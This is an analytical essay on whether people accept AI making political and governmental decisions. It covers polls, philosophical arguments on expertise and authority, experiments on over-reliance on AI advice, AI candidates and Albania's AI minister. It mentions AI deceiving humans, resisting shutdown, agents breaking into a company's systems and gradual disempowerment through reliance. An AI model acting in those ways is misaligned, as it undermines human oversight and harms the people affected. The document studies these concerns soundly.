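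In *How the World Lives with AI*, 37% agree that AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives, and 58% is the result for a separate question about trust. The Collective Intelligence Project's review of the year, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58% for the "better decisions" question, but this is probably a mix-up, and 37% is the figure to use. The two results were easy to confuse, as a third post, the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, puts the "better decisions" result under a heading about trusting chatbots more than representatives. The review also counts more than 10,000 participants in six dialogues, which is hard to reconcile with rounds of about 1,000 people, whereas the count in *How the World Lives with AI*, over 6,000 in seven rounds, fits.

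The snapshot post says that the global public "consistently reported" that AI could decide better, but the 37% who agreed are a minority. It also says that agreement rose slightly with each of three rounds between March and August 2025. With samples of about 1,000, a rise of two or three points between rounds could easily be due to chance.

People can trust a chatbot more than a politician without wanting either to rule. The trust question covered only whether chatbots act in people's best interests, and participants trusted family doctors even more than chatbots. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% trusted chatbots more than their representatives but didn't agree that AI could make better decisions.

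According to the review, 28% of participants thought that when an AI works out a better result, it should overrule the authorities or set existing rules aside. Most did not agree, even though the statement supposes that the AI has found something better.

### Does deference express distrust of politicians?

The pollsters mostly attributed these results to dissatisfaction with politicians. Diego Rubio, who ran the Spanish centre in 2019, said the result "probably relates to the growing mistrust citizens feel towards governments and politicians". Oscar Jonsson, one of the main researchers in 2021, pointed to a decades-long decline in belief in democracy, according to NBC Washington. Kendal described young Americans as disillusioned with institutions that had failed them.

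Testing this explanation requires comparing people who trust politicians with people who don't. The American poll is badly suited to this because the pollsters had just told every respondent that the public was unhappy with government.

*Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2023) compared support for six uses of AI among 1,115 members of a German online panel. Participants read a short introduction to AI and then rated each use from 1 to 5. The uses ranged from routine administrative tasks to taking decisions that politicians would otherwise take and competing in elections. Only routine administration scored above the midpoint. For the two uses that would replace politicians, average support was very low, and about 10% of participants were at or above the midpoint.

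In the Spanish centre's 2021 survey, 46% of Germans favoured algorithms in parliament. König attributes much of the difference to wording, since his question did not also offer a smaller parliament. His introduction listed real cases in which AI could assist or replace professionals, and did not disparage AI.

He also measured how much people favored each of five conceptions of democracy, using several statements for each, and checked how these views related to support for AI that replaces politicians.

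| Conception of democracy | What its supporters want | Support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal-democratic | Many competing views, and decisions that people can keep contesting | Lower |
| Populist | Politics that carries out the true will of the people | Lower |
| Technocratic | Experts who find the best decisions | No clear link |
| Post-democratic | Professional politicians who get on with it and leave citizens alone | Higher |
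| Majoritarian-relativist | Politics that gives people whatever they currently want | Higher |

The technocratic result is the surprising one, because theorists often describe rule by AI as the purest form of rule by experts. König suggests that people who favour experts have human experts in mind. The people most open to AI rule seem to care about getting acceptable results but little about how politics produces them.

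Distrust explained very little. Political disaffection, the feeling that politicians don't represent people like oneself, had no clear link with support for AI. People who were satisfied with how democracy works were somewhat less favourable to AI replacing politicians, as were people with more trust in institutions when König analysed that measure by itself. Despite these links, he concludes that support for AI is not mainly an expression of discontent. General optimism about AI mattered more. It was by far the best predictor of support for AI in administration and as an adviser to politicians, but its link with support for AI replacing them was less than half as strong.

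This is one survey in one country, from before the release of ChatGPT, and it shows only correlations. Everything the survey measured accounted for 16% of the differences between people on AI that replaces politicians, compared with 41% on AI in administration.

National differences in the 2021 survey are also at least as consistent with optimism about AI as with distrust. Spain, Italy and Estonia were the three European countries most in favour of algorithms in parliament and the three most willing to let an AI decide on welfare payments, where no politician is involved. The UK was at or near the bottom on both. Chinese respondents, who were the keenest on AI legislators, were also far more likely than Europeans to prefer a robot when ordering food in a cafeteria (56% against 20%). China has no competitive national elections, so Chinese respondents may also have felt they had little to lose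 by giving seats to an algorithm.

Younger people are usually more favourable, but not in every survey. The 2019 question showed no significant difference by age. A year later, 37% of Europeans aged 18 to 35 were excited about AI avatars in parliament, about twice the share among those over 55. In 2021, around 60% of those aged 25 to 34 backed algorithms in parliament, while most people over 55 were against. In 2024, 34.8% of those under 25 would have trusted an app to vote for them, compared with 8.8% of those aged 65 and over. The American poll left out everyone over 39, so it can't show whether younger and older people differ. Among those it covered, support for AI control of armies fell from 40% at ages 18 to 24 to 30% at ages 35 to 39.

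Either disillusionment or familiarity with technology could produce this pattern. In the German data, the AI optimists were younger, better educated and less interested in politics than other people. That looks more like enthusiasm for the technology and indifference to politics than anger at politicians.

There is little evidence on ideology. The 2019 survey found no significant difference between left and right, and the American pollster's article breaks the results down by sex, age and race, but not by party. More men than women favoured AI control of policy (46% against 37%). Among white voters, 29% supported letting AI determine people's rights, compared with 46% of Black and 50% of Hispanic voters. Groups with more reason to doubt that courts and legislatures protect them may feel they have less to lose. General questions about politicians would not measure this kind of distrust, and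 the poll did not measure trust at all, so it cannot confirm the explanation.

### The argument from competence

Some people who defer to AI may simply dislike parliament. Others argue that AI should decide because it makes better decisions than humans, and whoever makes better decisions should be in charge. Plato argued similarly for rule by philosophers, comparing the state to a ship that needs a trained navigator.

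The argument for giving AI the final say rests on two premises, that AI makes better decisions and that whoever makes better decisions should decide. Pollsters tend to ask about only one premise, or only about the conclusion. The 37% who thought that AI could make better decisions on their behalf accepted something like the first premise. The 28% who would let an AI override the authorities for a better outcome accepted the second, at least in that case. Some who disagreed with the override may have doubted the AI's calculation or objected to breaking rules, rather than rejecting the second premise.

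#### Better by whose standard?

In politics people often disagree about the standard itself, as with the choice between libraries and roads. König, drawing on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, argues that AI systems optimise goals that somebody has set in advance, whereas democratic politics includes deciding what the goals should be. The city's budget program can find the cheapest way to keep 95% of roads in good repair, but someone has to set that target.

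One reply is that voters could choose the goals and AI the means. This works for much of ordinary administration, but people often discover what they want only when they see the options. Few residents could say in advance how many pothole repairs they would give up to keep a branch library open, and many would change their answer on learning which library was about to close. A program that settles thousands of such trade-offs is choosing goals as well as means, even if the council wrote its instructions.

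A more ambitious reply is that AI could learn what each resident values and find the decision that serves them all best. The Spanish centre's avatars and interest-maximising algorithm would do roughly this. But even perfect knowledge of everyone's values doesn't settle how to combine them. Suppose closing the two libraries to pay for road repairs would make 900 residents slightly better off, by 1 point each on some agreed scale, and 100 regular library users much worse off, by 10 points each. A program that compares how many people gain and lose would close the libraries, while one that adds up the points would keep them open, because the total loss of 1,000 exceeds the total gain of 900. Each program is better by its own rule, and making the AI more intelligent wouldn't settle which rule the city should adopt.

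The argument that AI would make better decisions than humans is strongest for goals nearly everyone shares, such as preventing famines, epidemics and bank collapses. A system that reliably prevented these would decide better by almost any measure. Even here, people soon disagree about what to sacrifice for prevention, as they did over lockdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic.

#### Does expertise confer authority?

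The American philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that even if AI decides better, by a standard that all residents accept, it doesn't follow that AI should have the final say. He grants that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know more of the answers than others, but he denies that knowing better gives them a right to rule. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a doctor who knows exactly which operation a patient needs still has no right to perform it against his will.

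The objection rests on a requirement that any justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all of them, setting aside unreasonable points of view. Appeals to expertise rarely meet this requirement, because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A resident might accept that the budget program forecasts well but still suspect that it has an undetected bias or that its vendor will shape its choices. That suspicion is common. In the 2025 Global Dialogues, 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

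Estlund thinks democracy has authority because it is somewhat better than random choice at finding good decisions and doesn't rank some citizens above others. In his view, a procedure no better than a coin toss would lack authority, even if it treated everyone equally.

Jason Brennan, another American philosopher, replies in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right not to live under incompetent government, just as a defendant has a right not to have his fate decided by an ignorant or careless jury. His argument requires only that incompetence removes authority, not that expertise confers it. Brennan's own target is ignorant voters, but the same reasoning could be used against a human council that an AI clearly outperformed. However, a council can be outperformed without being incompetent. A jury of ordinary people who listen carefully keeps its authority even if a panel of retired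 judges would make fewer mistakes. To displace the council, a supporter of AI rule would have to show that the council's decisions are unacceptably bad, and then explain why an AI should replace it rather than a better council.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz ties authority more directly to expertise. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority is normally justified if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A driver who wants to avoid accidents does better by obeying traffic signals than by judging each junction for herself, and she would have the same reason to obey signals run by an AI. But Raz excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing whom to marry is clearly one of these, but it is much less clear whether a town's choice between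 libraries and roads is. People who disagree about AI rule may be disagreeing about which decisions belong in this category.

Supporters of AI rule can also accept Estlund's objection and ask for the public's permission. If residents vote to let the program set the budget because it does the job better, its authority comes from the vote rather than its competence. The public seems to want to be asked. In the Spanish centre's 2024 survey, 86.5% of Europeans said governments should get citizens' approval before using AI for public services such as welfare, visas and parole.

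Residents' permission is a good justification for giving an AI program the final say, as long as they can withdraw it. If they can end the arrangement at the next election, the program decides this year's budget, but residents still decide whether it keeps that power. A vote to hand over power permanently is harder to defend, since it would also bind residents who voted against it and children who had no vote.

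## What people do when AI advises, decides or stands for office

Surveys record what people say they would accept, so this section looks at how they act. In experiments on how people use an algorithm's advice, they often copy a chatbot's wrong answers. A few politicians have also offered the public an AI as a candidate or a minister. Candidates presented as AI have won very few votes, far fewer than polls on replacing politicians would suggest.

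### How researchers measure reliance

In the standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees some advice and may then revise the estimate. *Weight on advice* is how far she moves toward the advice, as a share of the distance she could have moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a councillor expects the city to be $8 million short next year. A budget program forecasts a shortfall of $12 million, and she settles on $11 million. Her weight on advice is (11 − 8) / (12 − 8) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, 0.5 that she moved halfway to the program's, and 1 that she adopted the program's figure. If the program had also forecast $8 million, the formula would divide by zero, so researchers have to drop such cases.

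To test whether people treat AI advice differently from human advice, researchers give everyone the same advice but tell some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. They then compare how much weight each group gives it, on average.

Giving the program a high weight can be justified. If the councillor's errors are independent of the program's, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate weighted average of their estimates gives the program a weight of *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²), where *s* is the typical size of her errors and *a* the typical size of the program's. If the program's errors are half as large as hers, the best weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so her weight of 0.75 was slightly too low. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5.

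Some decisions, such as whether to grant parole, have no midpoint. For these, researchers measure how often people switch to the AI's answer, or ask them in advance whose judgement should count.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people bet money on a human forecaster or a statistical model. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. Some first watched the model make fifteen forecasts and saw the true results. Others made fifteen forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

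The model was more accurate in all five studies. Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students, and 90–97% larger in another task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. This group was also less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in one study the difference could be due to chance.

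The confidence ratings help explain why. In the first study, people with no experience of either forecaster were more confident in the model than in themselves (3.04 versus 2.70 out of 5). Confidence in the model was 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. People who had seen only their own, larger errors were not clearly less confident in themselves. Algorithm aversion, as Dietvorst and colleagues call it, was therefore a reaction to seeing the model make mistakes.

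Four years later, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported an apparently opposite result. Ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. In one experiment, participants guessed how heavy a person was from a photograph, and the average weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. The effect also appeared when people forecast the popularity of songs and whether one person would find another attractive.

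The results are mostly consistent. Logg and colleagues and the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues both found some trust in algorithms among people who had not seen them make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people lost much of this trust after seeing the algorithm err.

People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues found that participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, although this compares two separate studies. Some of what looks like distrust of machines may be confidence in one's own judgement. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.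 If the same holds in a city, councillors will resist the budget program more than residents do, because it would replace the councillors' own judgement and not the residents'.

A related difference is whom the decision affects. *Algorithm Appreciation*, Boston University's summary of the 2019 paper, notes that research on algorithm aversion had focused on decisions people make for themselves, and suggests that people may feel more detached when deciding for others.

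The type of task only partly explains whether people trust algorithms. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Noah Castelo and colleagues found that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective. But Logg and colleagues found that people preferred the algorithm even for predicting attraction, which seems highly subjective. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that consumers often preferred to let an algorithm decide, and that what they stood to gain or lose influenced this choice more than the algorithm's relative accuracy did.

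People also tolerate an algorithm's errors better if they have some control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that participants would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly, and the size of the permitted change made little difference. A city council might likewise accept the program's budget if it could amend 1% of it. The program would still decide the other 99%, so councillors who cared about their power over the budget would be giving up most of that power.

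### Experiments on excessive reliance

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested whether people would rely on an unreliable machine in simulated decisions to kill. Participants briefly saw a series of images, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, which they could change before deciding whether to fire a missile.

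The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they usually reversed their judgement and were less confident. Heeding the robot lowered their accuracy from about 70% in their first answers to about 50% in their final ones. Because the task was designed to leave participants unsure of what they had seen, they had good reason to consider a second opinion, but they were wrong to assume that the robot had seen the images better than they had.

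Chatbots can give opinions on almost any subject, with reasons. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still working out the solution oneself.

Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the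 others, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without the chatbot, even though about half its answers were wrong.

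The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, or 14.3 points, is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the puzzles it got wrong. Assuming that an unopened chatbot had no effect, accuracy fell by about 14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points when they did consult it, so people lost a correct answer to wrong advice in roughly a quarter of those consultations. Right advice helped more than wrong advice hurt, so when the chatbot was wrong half the time, its users still got about 51% correct, slightly more than people working alone.

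In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy with and without the chatbot, but did not clearly change how well people told good advice from bad. The third experiment tested whether incentives and feedback would make people more careful. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

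The effect of feedback fits the earlier finding that visible errors reduce reliance. But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants mostly abandoned the model, whereas these participants still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, even though they could see that it had misled them. One possible reason is that the chatbot explained each answer, and a plausible explanation may restore trust where a number alone would not. Another is that participants could choose between the chatbot's answer and their own on each puzzle, instead of making one choice for all of them.

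In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

A current chatbot would make far fewer errors on these puzzles than the researchers built into theirs, so participants used to reliable chatbots had some reason to trust this one. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be rational. The puzzles have correct answers, unlike a choice between libraries and roads, so the experiments don't show whether people would defer to AI as readily on questions of values.

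### AI candidates in Cheyenne and Brighton

In 2024, two men each ran for office as the human representative of an AI. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. He won 327 votes in the August primary, about 3%. In the British general election in July, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in the constituency of Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". He won 179 votes, or 0.3%, and came last.

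Miller proposed to carry out whatever VIC decided, which comes close to full delegation of the mayor's powers, although nothing would have stopped him from breaking his promise. Endacott proposed to use AI as an assistant and leave the decisions to residents. The AI would talk with constituents and turn their views into policies, a panel of local volunteers would approve or reject these, and Endacott would vote in Parliament accordingly.

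These totals are much smaller than the 31% of British respondents who favoured an algorithm in parliament in the Spanish university's 2021 survey. But support is harder to win in an election than in a poll, because a voter can approve of the idea and still prefer a candidate whose party might govern, and unknown independents usually do badly whatever they propose. A candidate's share of the vote also depends on the number of opponents. Michihito Matsuda, who ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in 2018 on a promise of AI government, won about 9% against only two opponents.

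The election results show that hardly anyone in Cheyenne or Brighton wanted AI in office enough to vote for it over another candidate. A poll can't measure this, because respondents can support AI without giving up a vote for someone else. A survey experiment could separate AI's appeal from the candidate's by describing the same unknown independent with and without an AI making the decisions.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

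In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI minister called Diella ("sun"). He had won an election that May, but Albanians did not vote on whether to have an AI minister. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. A state agency, the National Agency for Information Society, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

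Rama said that Diella, the virtual minister, would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which firms bid for government contracts, and make them completely free of corruption. Reporter.gr's report on the announcement, *Ράμα*, notes that the government gave no details of human oversight, so Rama could have meant that Diella would decide under supervision or entirely on its own. Legally, a human remained in charge, because the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

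Rama argued for an AI minister on the grounds of honesty, not intelligence. He told the *New York Times* that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, and that fair dealing is hard in a "country of cousins" (Ta Nea, *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό*, 2026). A resident who thinks officials are corrupt could accept this argument even if she thinks AI judges bids no better than a competent human.

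The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. On 18 September 2025 the government played parliament a video in which the avatar, a woman in traditional dress, answered critics who objected that it wasn't human. Opposition members protested loudly. The new government's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, but members were voting on the whole programme, so the result doesn't show how many of them wanted an AI minister. There is even less evidence of public opinion. Reporter.gr quotes social media users who predicted that even Diella would be corrupted in Albania and that the stealing would continue, but such comments don't show what most Albanians thought.

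During Diella's first year in office, the actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the government and Rama for €1 million. She had agreed to appear as the assistant on e-Albania but not as a minister, and said that people in the street now took her for a member of the government. In early 2026 a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case proceed, Ta Nea reports.

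The other dispute bears directly on Rama's main argument. Prosecutors accuse the head of the agency that built Diella, and her deputy, of breaking procurement rules and working with a criminal group to rig tenders. The alleged bribes include wine boxes full of cash, and the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. These details come from 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which summarizes an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. No court has convicted the suspects, and Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders.

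Even so, the case exposes a gap in the argument that a machine can't take bribes, because the people who choose its data, maintain it and check its results still can. Giving an AI authority over tenders may in practice give that authority to whoever runs it. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government whom the investigators interviewed, says the main question is who controls the data and who guarantees its integrity.

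The government's description of Diella has since become more modest. At the United Nations in September 2026, Rama said that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)). In November the government presented a new system of centralised purchasing in a video message from the avatar (24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026)). AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that firms needn't gather paperwork for every bid (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is to join Diella (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026)).

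None of these tasks involves choosing who wins a contract. Fourteen months after promising an AI minister that would award every tender, Rama described a role that was mostly assistance. Albania therefore shows that a government can give an AI a high office without giving it much power, but it offers little evidence about how people respond to an AI that really governs.

### Does following advice mean accepting authority?

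A farmer who harvests early because the forecast predicts hail is treating the forecast as evidence. He relies completely on the weather service, but he hasn't accepted that it has a right to tell him when to harvest. On Raz's account, an authority's directive is meant to replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, not just add another reason to it. Someone who accepts a court's authority pays the fine even if she is sure the judge was mistaken.

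Weight on advice can't distinguish trust in a program's accuracy from acceptance of its authority. One councillor might copy the program's forecast because it has been right for five years, and another because she thinks the program is entitled to settle the matter. Both adopt the forecast in full, so both have a weight of 1. Their behaviour would differ only if each had strong evidence that the program was wrong. The first would then stop copying it, while the second would carry out its decision under protest, as a mayor does after losing a council vote.

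The experiments on reliance didn't create this situation. Holbrook's participants could ignore the robot and Shaw and Nave's could ignore the chatbot, and neither machine claimed a right to be obeyed. Dietvorst and colleagues came somewhat closer. In their first study, participants who chose the model agreed to let their bonus depend entirely on ten rounds of forecasts they had not yet seen. But they did it to earn more money, and only their own bonus was at stake. Copying a chatbot's answer is weak evidence that someone would accept its authority, and still weaker evidence that they would consider it legitimate.

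#### Can reliance transfer power by itself?

Reliance might shift power to AI even if nobody accepts its authority. Suppose the council adopts the budget program as an adviser. Its drafts are good, so the council approves the first one with a few changes and the next with none. After several years the finance office has little left to do and shrinks from twelve people to two. A councillor who wants to depart from the draft now has to produce her own figures, and she will get the blame if her alternative goes wrong. By the tenth year the program sets the budget in practice, though the council never voted to delegate it. Some writers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for this process when it is repeated across many institutions.

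There is some evidence for the individual steps. *Worse Than Human?* reports that people tend to keep default settings, so they may keep an algorithm they would not have chosen. Skills can also fade. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students retained less mathematics when they used generative AI, whereas calculators and search engines saved time without such a decline. In a 2025 study of Polish endoscopy centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that after the centres introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it detected precancerous growths in about 22% of colonoscopies, down from 28% before. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the centres may have contributed.

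Chatbots could broaden the process. Unlike a calculator, which can take over only arithmetic, a chatbot lets people defer "on any question, at any moment", according to a Wharton Executive Education (2026) article on Shaw and Nave's work. Shaw and Nave add that users may not know when or why they have deferred; those who don't notice are unlikely to take the decision back.

The counterargument is that people can stop relying on AI whenever they like, so a council that can reclaim its power by reading its own budget hasn't really lost it. Several of the experiments support this. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants stopped using the model after seeing it make fairly small errors, even when that cost them money. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot at most once, and in the third, offering money and feedback doubled the rate at which people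 rejected its mistakes. People can also regain lost skills with practice, and a city can hire accountants.

This reply works for the people in the experiments, who could ignore the AI without penalty and, in some cases, saw its mistakes within seconds. A council may have neither advantage. Errors in a revenue forecast take a year to appear, and no later result will settle whether closing the libraries was a mistake. It is also harder for an organisation than for a person to stop using the AI. A councillor can simply stop reading the program's advice, but a city that has dismissed its finance office can't produce its own budget the next month.

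How much power a council loses by relying on AI therefore depends largely on whether it keeps staff who can still do the work. If two accountants prepare an independent forecast every year, the council can compare it with the program's, notice errors and take over if necessary. Their salaries will look wasteful as long as the program performs well. The experiments tested individuals for about an hour, so they can't show whether councils would keep paying for this. Finding out would require studies that follow organisations for years and record whether any return to human judgement after relying on AI.

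## Opposition to AI authority and its reasons

Many people who use AI don't want it to have power over them. By summer 2026, 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Yet fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% thought AI shouldn't be used at all, even as an adviser. The survey's 5,154 respondents were not a random sample.

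People may oppose AI authority because they expect the AI to make mistakes, because they would have nobody to complain to when it does, or because they think people should govern themselves however good the AI is. A better AI might win over people with the first objection, but it wouldn't persuade those with the third.

### Loss of human decision-making as a reason not to build superhuman AI

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a survey of 2,000 US adults that the firm Bryson Gillette conducted in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Respondents rated six risks of superhuman AI as good or bad reasons not to develop it, and took a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do. The table shows the share who called each risk a good reason, among all respondents and among the highest and lowest scorers on the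 test.

| Reason not to develop superhuman AI | All | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Replacement of human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| Concentration of power in whoever creates it | 65% | 75% | 48% |
| AI improving beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 52% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | 66% | 50% |

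Respondents rated the replacement of human decision-making almost exactly as they rated human extinction. Some may consider the two equally good reasons, but more likely, many had a general view of superhuman AI and gave every risk on the list much the same answer. If so, the 65% measures unease about such AI at least as much as any objection to machines making decisions.

People can also see a good reason against something without opposing it. In the same poll, 67% called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, so at least 32% saw good reasons on both sides.

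According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or only once it is confirmed to be controllable and safe. That total includes 30% who said never, which leaves about 34% who would accept it after proof. Only 17% said never to expert-level AI, which matches skilled professionals without exceeding them. The 13-point difference may come from people who object to being surpassed, or from people who think nobody could control a machine so much smarter than its makers.

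Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI that set "enormous benefits" against "extreme risks". It mentioned discoveries beyond the reach of human researchers, but also planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations". Though the description covered both sides, few respondents had probably thought much about a machine outmanoeuvring organisations before reading it. The poll's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, also has a clear position. In its account of the poll, it treats the answers as a mandate for policymakers and accuses many AI companies of hampering efforts to create safeguards. An earlier poll with different wording produced a similar figure. In September 2023, 63% of voters told YouGov that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence (Vox, *AI that’s smarter than humans?*), although that poll's sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, also favours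 regulation.

The gap between high and low scorers on decision-making, 75% versus 49%, is too large to be due to chance. But the test partly measured belief in the danger. It asked whether AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and counted "already can" as correct. People who believe AI can resist shutdown therefore score higher, and they also have more reason to fear losing control of it. By contrast, people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46%.

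Some respondents probably agreed with whatever they read. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so a few must have supported both.

### Expecting AI to take over and objecting to it

A person can expect AI to escape human control, object to AI authority, or both. Polls about "losing control" usually measure a mixture of the two attitudes.

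The share of Americans who report fearing an AI catastrophe depends heavily on how the question is worded. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos in October 2026 that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from about the same time, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Ipsos ran both polls, and much of the gap probably comes from the difference between "could" and "high risk", and some from extinction being a narrower outcome than a risk to humanity's future. The 62% figure was about the same as in August 2025, even though AI agents had broken into another company's systems during the year between.

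Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, measured expectations more directly. They invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedes between June and October 2024, and 1,026 responded. About a third (33.9%) thought AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Oddly, fewer (28.4%) thought computers and robots would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans. Perhaps respondents thought of plumbing and nursing when they read about jobs, and of films when they read about superintelligence. Fors Connolly and colleagues classed 42% of the sample as ambivalent, and most of this group expected both medical breakthroughs and machines beyond human control.

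How concerned people say they are about an outcome can depend on both whether they expect it and whether they object to it. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), a survey of 1,509 US adults, 69% were concerned about "AI dominating humans", with 28.3% somewhat concerned and 41.1% very or extremely concerned. The question did not define domination. A respondent who was "not at all concerned" may have thought it would never happen or may not have objected to it.

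Americans come closer to objecting to AI authority when they say what they want done about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, including most Democrats and most Republicans. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with only about half of Republicans, the Los Angeles Times reports. But losing control of AI may not be people's main worry. When pollsters made voters choose between that and economic disruption, they leaned towards economic disruption as the greater concern, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*.

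AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the US public, but about as likely to want more control over how it is used in their own lives. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, while 57% of the experts and 55% of the public wanted more control.

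People can also fear AI without rejecting it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September 2026, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. They preferred to slow it down rather than stop it, partly because they thought the United States needed AI to compete with China. Rising anger may be a better sign of growing objection, because people tend to be angry about what somebody is doing to them, whereas they can be afraid of an accident. According to Rutgers, the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

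### An experiment on AI in British public services

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react to learning about the risks of handing government work to AI. They recruited 1,201 people in the UK from an opt-in panel and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three scenarios, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each scenario.
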